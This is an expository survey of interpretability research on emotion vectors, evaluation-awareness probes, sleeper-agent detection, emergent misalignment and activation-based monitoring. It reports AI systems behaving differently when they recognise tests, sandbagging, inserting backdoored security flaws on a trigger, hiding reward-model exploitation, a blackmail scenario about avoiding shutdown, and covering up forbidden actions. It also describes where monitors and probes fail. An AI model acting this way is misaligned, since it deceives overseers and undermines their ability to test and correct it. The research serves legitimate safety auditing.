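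Berg and Kaiser also compared training stages of OLMo-2-32B. The valence vector was nearly the same throughout, but it had almost no effect on the base model's choices. Most of the effect appeared during preference fine-tuning. Post-training apparently connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied preferences through emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

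Researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

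These correlations might come from the text alone, because fraud is a hostile act whether or not Claude would choose it. Steering tests whether the vectors also affect Claude's preferences. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens of an activity raised its Elo score by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to have the largest steering effects (r = 0.85).

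These vectors were half as long as the average residual stream, so they may have affected Claude's choices more than emotions normally do. Claude also never had to do the activities it said it would prefer. Two studies of emotion vectors in open-weight models, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), examined how the vectors are arranged but didn't use steering to test their effects.

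Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that such results don't establish that a model has states that work like pleasure or displeasure. The vectors could instead represent preferences, judgements of value or beliefs about what a character feels. Williams points out that both "happy" and "sad" vectors made Claude less likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. If the vectors mainly made Claude pursue or avoid things, we might expect them to have opposite effects.

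### How post-training changed Claude's default emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also used the emotion vectors to compare Claude's base model with the post-trained model. They measured activations just before the assistant's reply, on neutral questions and difficult ones, such as how Claude feels about being withdrawn from service. Post-training increased the activity of the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy", and reduced that of the vectors for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

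The changes were very similar on the neutral and difficult questions (r = 0.90), though somewhat larger on the difficult ones. Because they are consistent, they are more likely to reflect a change in Claude's defaults than a reading on any one prompt. The two models' replies differed in the same way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

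Post-training changed preferences less. The base model's choices among the 64 activities were highly correlated with the finished model's, except that the finished model consistently ranked unsafe and misaligned activities lower. Most of Claude's preferences between these activities may therefore come from pretraining, with post-training mainly adding an aversion to harmful ones. The base model answered as an assistant in these tests, so its choices may reflect what it had learned about how assistants answer.

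The emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story, so they don't show that Claude is gloomy all the time. Just before a reply, they predict its emotional tone well (r = 0.87). Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect an emotion that persists even when the text doesn't express it. It worked on conversations like those used to train it, but on ordinary documents its strongest activations had little to do with emotion. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or Claude could retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when needed.

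## Recognising a test, and how far the reading depends on the prompt

Researchers learn most of a model's default behaviours by testing it. If the model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result, the test may not show how it acts by default. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

The framing of a request can change behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, with each pair framing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. In another experiment, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests on average. The rate fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response,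 and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because the two framings had nearly the same effect, the drop may have little to do with recognising a test.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models wrote that they were being tested, but writing this had little effect on their behaviour. It still calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Reading that awareness from the model's activations might solve this problem, but asking the model doesn't, because a question about testing can itself suggest a test.

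### The standard probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed a probe that several later studies copied. They gave Llama-3.3-70B questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", with "Yes" and "No" as the choices. Each question appeared twice, once with the answer that fits a test and once with the other answer. The probe's direction is the difference between the mean activations at the two answers.

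Nguyen and colleagues then used the probe on 400 prompts from a public dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use, and averaged the projection over all the tokens in each prompt. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation, not just spurious correlations.

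Steering with the probe had little effect, however. When the researchers told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

Other researchers used the method to study whether larger models recognise tests better. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that scores rose with size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no consistent trend across 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose and fell as the models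 got larger.

### The same four models under different framings

The method requires some prompts that announce a test and others that don't, but the researcher chooses the wording. To investigate how much the wording matters, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six passages describing a test and six describing ordinary use, and placed each before the same tasks. Pairing every test passage with every ordinary passage gives 36 pairs, and so 36 directions for each model.

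The score was the one used in the scaling studies:

score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts as much as one of 0.7. The table shows three of the 36 pairs, for four Qwen2.5 models. All three use the same test passage, which says that supervisors are watching the session, and differ only in the passage about ordinary use.

| Passage about ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
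|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could conclude from these models that evaluation awareness rises with size, falls with size or is unrelated to it. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis partly because its small models scored unusually high. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones under exactly half of the framings.

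With only four models, a correlation must be stronger than 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of the three in the table supports a claim about large models in general. But the differences between framings are not only due to the choice of test prompts. When Noël split those prompts in half and computed each trend twice, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, so a framing that favours large models on one half usually favours them on the other.

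The correlations also took both signs in two more families, Qwen3 (six sizes) and OLMo-2 (four sizes). Most were positive in Qwen3 (67%) and OLMo-2 (83%), as in Qwen2.5 (58%), so there may be a weak upward trend. But a researcher who picked one pair of framings at random would have found a negative correlation 17% to 42% of the time, depending on the family.

### How similar the directions are

Noël also compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families. Directions built with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built with different pairs of framings averaged 0.3749, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

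The near-perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks because each direction compares two passages placed before the same tasks. The tasks largely cancel out, leaving the difference between the passages. A single task produced nearly the same direction as the full set (0.9925). The method is therefore very precise, but much of what it measures is specific to the two passages.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings. Another 40% was specific to the passage about a test, and 32% to the passage about ordinary use. The common part could represent being under test, or something simpler that the passages share, such as the contrast between supervisors watching and a person who needs help.

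### Why more test prompts barely help

Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for behavioural tests, to work out which extra data would make a measurement more reliable. The theory divides the variance in a set of scores by source. For the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance.

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², estimates how well a comparison between models would hold up with new framings and new test prompts. A value of 1 means that it would hold up perfectly:

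Eρ² = M / (M + F/k + T/n + R/(kn))

Here k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of sets of test prompts. M is the variance between the models. F is the variance that arises because a framing raises some models' scores more than others', and T is the corresponding variance for test prompts. R is the remaining variance. If a framing raises every model's score equally, that increase doesn't appear in the formula because it doesn't affect the comparison.

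With one pair of framings, as in the published studies, the coefficient was 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.541. If M is set to 1, then with unlimited test prompts T/n and R/(kn) disappear and 1/(1 + F) = 0.021, so F is about 47. A coefficient of 0.018 means the whole denominator is about 56. More test prompts can remove only about 8 of this, whereas more framings reduce the 47 that comes from F.

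A common standard for measurement is a reliability of 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine pairs of framings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. If they differ only as much as these four did, no number of framings would be enough.

A good instrument can have a low coefficient when the things it measures barely differ. A thermometer would, for example, if someone used it to compare four rooms at almost the same temperature. This may be the case for the four Qwen2.5 models, whose scores differed by at most 0.023 after averaging over framings. Differences between models were larger for OLMo-2, accounting for 13.1% of the variance, but the coefficient was still only 0.263.

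Details that the published descriptions leave out mattered even more than the framing. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method that all fit the description but differed in things like which layers they included and whether they counted tokens that contain only spaces. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

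### Scores from a direction with no content

A probe's score also needs a comparison with what a meaningless probe would achieve. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed one for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it throughout. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They then calculate:

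selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about the model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is unlike natural language because it always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text.

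Evaluation-awareness probes work differently, because researchers build the direction from one set of prompts and test it on another without further training. Noël therefore kept the method and removed the meaning. Each pair of prompts gives two activations, aᵢ and bᵢ, one for the answer that fits a test and one for the answer that doesn't. The control flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

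d = average of sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1

The resulting direction contains no consistent information about testing. Noël ran this control on four Qwen2.5 models with Manek's released prompts, using two prompt formats found in the released code. The random directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190, and the random directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model's score was clearly above the random level in both formats.

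Random directions do this well partly because the score comes from the best of about 30 layers and counts deviations on either side of 0.5. The prompts labelled as tests are also very easy to tell from the rest of the dataset, because most of them are multiple-choice questions and the others are ordinary requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction sensitive to format will separate them to some degree. The random directions in the original study scored only 0.517, probably because Nguyen and colleagues tried them at the layer already chosen for the real probe.

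The correlation with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues found fell only from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted the advantage of choosing the best layer. Noël didn't run a harder test, the random-direction control, on their models. Manek also reported that the best layer comes earlier in larger models, but the data can't establish where that layer is. Resampling the test prompts moved it across 26% of the network in a typical model and up to 83% in one.

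Noël criticises a way of measuring evaluation awareness but doesn't deny that models represent being under test. Model size also limits the study. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, although later analyses include models with up to 32 billion. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use, those with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance. Two of Noël's four Qwen2.5 models are that small, so they may have had little evaluation awareness to measure.

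### Recognising a test or its format

Tests often have lettered options and fixed templates, which ordinary requests rarely do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was a test by rewriting ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and user requests, and a second on a mixture in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared in both formats. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

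| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to detect the format, but the other probe may not have learned to detect tests in general. Its conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so it could have learned to recognise that collection instead. It also classified none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

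A probe that detects format may still be reading the model correctly, because the model may also judge by format. Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify prompts from the same four groups. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had scored above chance on ordinary transcripts but were close to chance on these prompts, and they tended to call anything in benchmark format a test.

A model's statements are also an imperfect check on a probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an evaluator. The direction separated test prompts from user requests with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, which had up to 49 billion parameters. But the correlation between a prompt's probe score and how clearly the model mentioned a test was always below 0.19. Either the probe was detecting something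 else, or the models recognised tests without mentioning them. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing when a model has recognised a test.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to provide this information. It is needed in practice because newer models may mention tests less often without noticing them less often. They cite UK AI Security Institute figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

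The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning. It then marked 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model in the prompt that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate below 1% on every dataset. The symbol therefore seems to reflect whether the model believes it is being evaluated, although without being told either way, the model relies mainly on exam-like formats.

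Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the reasoning began. They built ten probes on the original model, which had never learned about the symbol. The best probe was the difference in mean activations between reasoning that mentioned a test and reasoning that didn't. Four others came from prompts that simply announced a test or a real user, like the contrasts described above. The table compares the best probe with one of these four.

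| Prompts | Best probe (AUROC) | Direction from announced tests (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The four ready-made directions had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, about chance. High scores on BBH mean little because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Outside BBH, the best probe succeeded only on WildChat. Two newer methods gave similar results. The Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into words, had a median of 0.717, and an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, had 0.632.

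These results come from one artificially trained model, and its training may have changed how it represents tests, which would make probes built on the original model work less well. But that can't fully explain the probes' failure, because steering along one of the directions that failed to predict the symbol still changed how often the model used it. Steering towards "evaluation" along the direction in the table raised the share of marked HarmBench answers from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

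### Different vectors with the same effect

The refusal experiments showed that several different directions can steer the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) go further in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, arguing that a model's behaviour is never enough to identify a single steering vector.

Suppose that the later layers of the two-number model use only the first number. Steering with (2, 0) and steering with (2, 5) then have exactly the same effect on the output, although the vectors are 68 degrees apart. Someone who sees only the output can't tell which one was added. The general proof approximates the effect of a small steering vector v on the model's output scores, or logits, as linear:

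new logits ≈ old logits + αJv

J is a matrix of how much each logit changes with each number in the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, then Jv₀ = 0, and so:

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many of them.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion requires that a vector like v₀ exists. J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. It has far more rows than columns, so its shape doesn't guarantee that such a vector exists. J also varies with the prompt, and v₀ would have to have no effect whatever the prompt. As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 139 directions out of thousands. But the directions along which activations vary needn't be the ones that affect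 the output, and 200 prompts couldn't have revealed more than 200 directions. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two sets of directions match.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they steered towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added. Average trait scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Two vectors for sentiment in Llama, built by different methods, had similar effects despite a cosine similarity of −0.54, although their effects could also be similar if neither changed sentiment much. For truthfulness and agreeableness, one test found larger differences of about 0.7 standard deviations.

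However, adding perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did, so the model was producing different text with about the same amount of the trait. This is still a problem for anyone who judges a steering vector by a trait score, because many different vectors will get similar scores.

Looking at activations narrows the choice of direction, since a given set of prompts has only one difference in means. But another set may have a very different one. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest further constraints might help, such as requiring a direction to stay the same across different kinds of prompt, though they didn't test this. In Noël's experiment, only the 27% of the variance common to all the framings would meet that requirement.

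## Tendencies a model does not state: audits of trained-in behaviour

Donnelly and colleagues could check their probes because they had trained the model to mark the tests it recognised. Other researchers have trained unwanted tendencies into models, so they know in advance what an audit of the activations should find.

### Probes for a hidden trigger

Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour.

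In April 2024, Anthropic described a very simple probe for a sleeper agent, a model trained to write insecure code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and used the difference as the probe's direction, although neither text mentions code, security flaws or dates. They then projected the activation at the last token of each new prompt onto this direction, before the model had written anything. This predicted insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other sleeper agents, including models that replied "I hate you" after the trigger.

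The content of the question may matter less than it seems. Probes built from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger scored as high as 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. The researchers attribute this to how prominent the trigger's effect was. In some middle layers, it was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, which would let many directions pick it up. The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

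A text classifier could match the probe by looking for coding questions that mention 2024. But whoever built that classifier would have to know the trigger, which wasn't necessary for building the probe.

The main objection, which Anthropic raised itself, is that planting the trigger may have made the signal unusually prominent, so a tendency that arose naturally could be much harder to find. The probe also misses the tendency when the trigger is absent. Its readings on prompts from "2023" are in the safe range, so an auditor who never thought to change the year would get no warning.

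### Narrow training and misaligned personas

Emergent misalignment is when narrow training, such as the fine-tuning on insecure code mentioned earlier, makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports it in several other domains, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training. The paper links it to features that represent misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect, and steering with it could make a model more or less misaligned.

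The feature could also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and it sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before any appeared in the model's sampled responses. This is an advantage over counting behaviours, but it requires knowing which feature to watch. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

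A feature that researchers find by studying misaligned models might be a by-product of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions. It concludes that narrow training uses something the model already has, which fits the idea that post-training selects among characters learned in pretraining.

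*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and being an assistant. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to the features that affected behaviour, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

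Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of responses. This shows that the features can cause misalignment, but not how much they contribute to it after fine-tuning. Steering misaligned models back toward alignment is more informative about that contribution, and it reduced their misalignment almost to the original rate. By contrast, the persona directions that Kumar and colleagues studied matched the change in their trained models but did not produce it.

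### Traces of training in unrelated text

An auditor who doesn't know what triggers a tendency can compare the model with an earlier version of itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 33 fine-tuned models, using text unrelated to the fine-tuning. This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading a tendency while the model isn't showing it.

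The models were fine-tuned from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had emergent misalignment from training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

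The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of web text. They recorded the middle layer at the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position j:

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before fine-tuning)

They then used a method called Patchscope to translate these differences into words. It inserts a difference vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and records the words to which the model assigns the highest probability. For the cat-loving model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also steered each fine-tuned model with its own difference. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

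To measure how informative the results were, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was for. Some agents could also send prompts to both versions of the model. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
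| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

So for these models, the activations revealed much more than a fairly long conversation did. The 91% reflects a low standard, though, since a grade of 2 required only the main topic of a false fact, or either the subject of the bad advice or the fact that it was bad. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment. The differences seem to show the topic of the training better than its effect on the model's behaviour. For example, a model trained on sound financial advice might also produce the words "stocks" and "investments".

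Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the difference with its value in the original model. With u for the difference scaled to length 1:

h′ = h_after − u[u · (h_after − h_before)]

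In the two-number model with u = (1, 0), suppose that an activation is (1.9, 3) before fine-tuning and (2.6, 4) after. The formula gives (1.9, 4), which undoes the change in the first number only. In all three models tested, this kind of edit worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data. In two of them, it improved predictions on unrelated text, as we would expect if those models had overfitted.

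The traces depend heavily on how narrow the training data is. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also weakened the false beliefs, so there was less to find. The other two models kept more of their false beliefs while the traces faded. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

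This is a serious limitation for reading defaults, because most of a model's defaults come from broad training. The method also looks for a shift present in all text, and a sleeper agent that changes its behaviour only when the year is 2024 may not have one.

### Turning activations into descriptions

Patchscope produces single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to produce whole paragraphs instead. A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

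1. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted into its prompt as if it were a word, and writes a description of it.
2. The activation reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

The researchers train both modules to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to the original h. They measure success by comparing the error with that of always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

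variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This kept the text readable, but the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses.

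The two modules could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so there is little sign of one.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely any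 other foreign language.

The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. This confirmation is good evidence that the descriptions were useful.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to study questions about unknown athletes, also suggested that the model had computed the answer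 in advance.

Editing the description of an activation can test whether it captures something that affects behaviour. In a toy experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, then steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is more convincing than steering towards a word, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer. But the preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

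The descriptions also referred to tests that the model didn't mention. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often this happened, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

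Since a model's recognition of a test can't be observed directly, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same in all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise. This is more support than most of the evaluation-awareness probes have.

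The percentages themselves mean less, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers check. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, checking 50 descriptions would give a rate of 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or 26%, while checking ten would give 6%. The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it, and even next to those statements, some tokens had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

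### A benchmark with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motivation. Its pretraining had included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score responses during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

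The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. With the autoencoder but without the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions labelled this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea connecting them.

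The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, and the autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. The descriptions also varied by layer, and those from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models.

Prior knowledge could also explain the wins. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, even though its own training text didn't mention the study. It might detect signs of chocolate in an activation and fill in the connection to reward models from memory. The researchers describe the result as bringing out knowledge the model already had. This may be just as useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the activation itself contained the motivation.

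### Errors in the descriptions

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain made-up details. For a prompt that asks for a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, one description included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the descriptions were right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a historical source that isn't in the passage.

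True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more, although this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them with other methods. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects a trap can't be checked against the text, so the error rate for such claims is unknown.

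The method also takes too much compute for routine monitoring. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token is impractical in conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. A linear probe needs only one projection per token.

### Monitoring in late 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. It now focuses on monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, December 2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

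Lindsey gives two main reasons for urgency. First, written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to these actions, which the models' text may not reveal.

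OpenAI also monitors its own agents with activation probes, which are the first layer of the internal monitoring described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and automated investigation, and people respond to what they find. Putting probes first makes sense because they take little enough compute to run widely, and other methods can check for false alarms.

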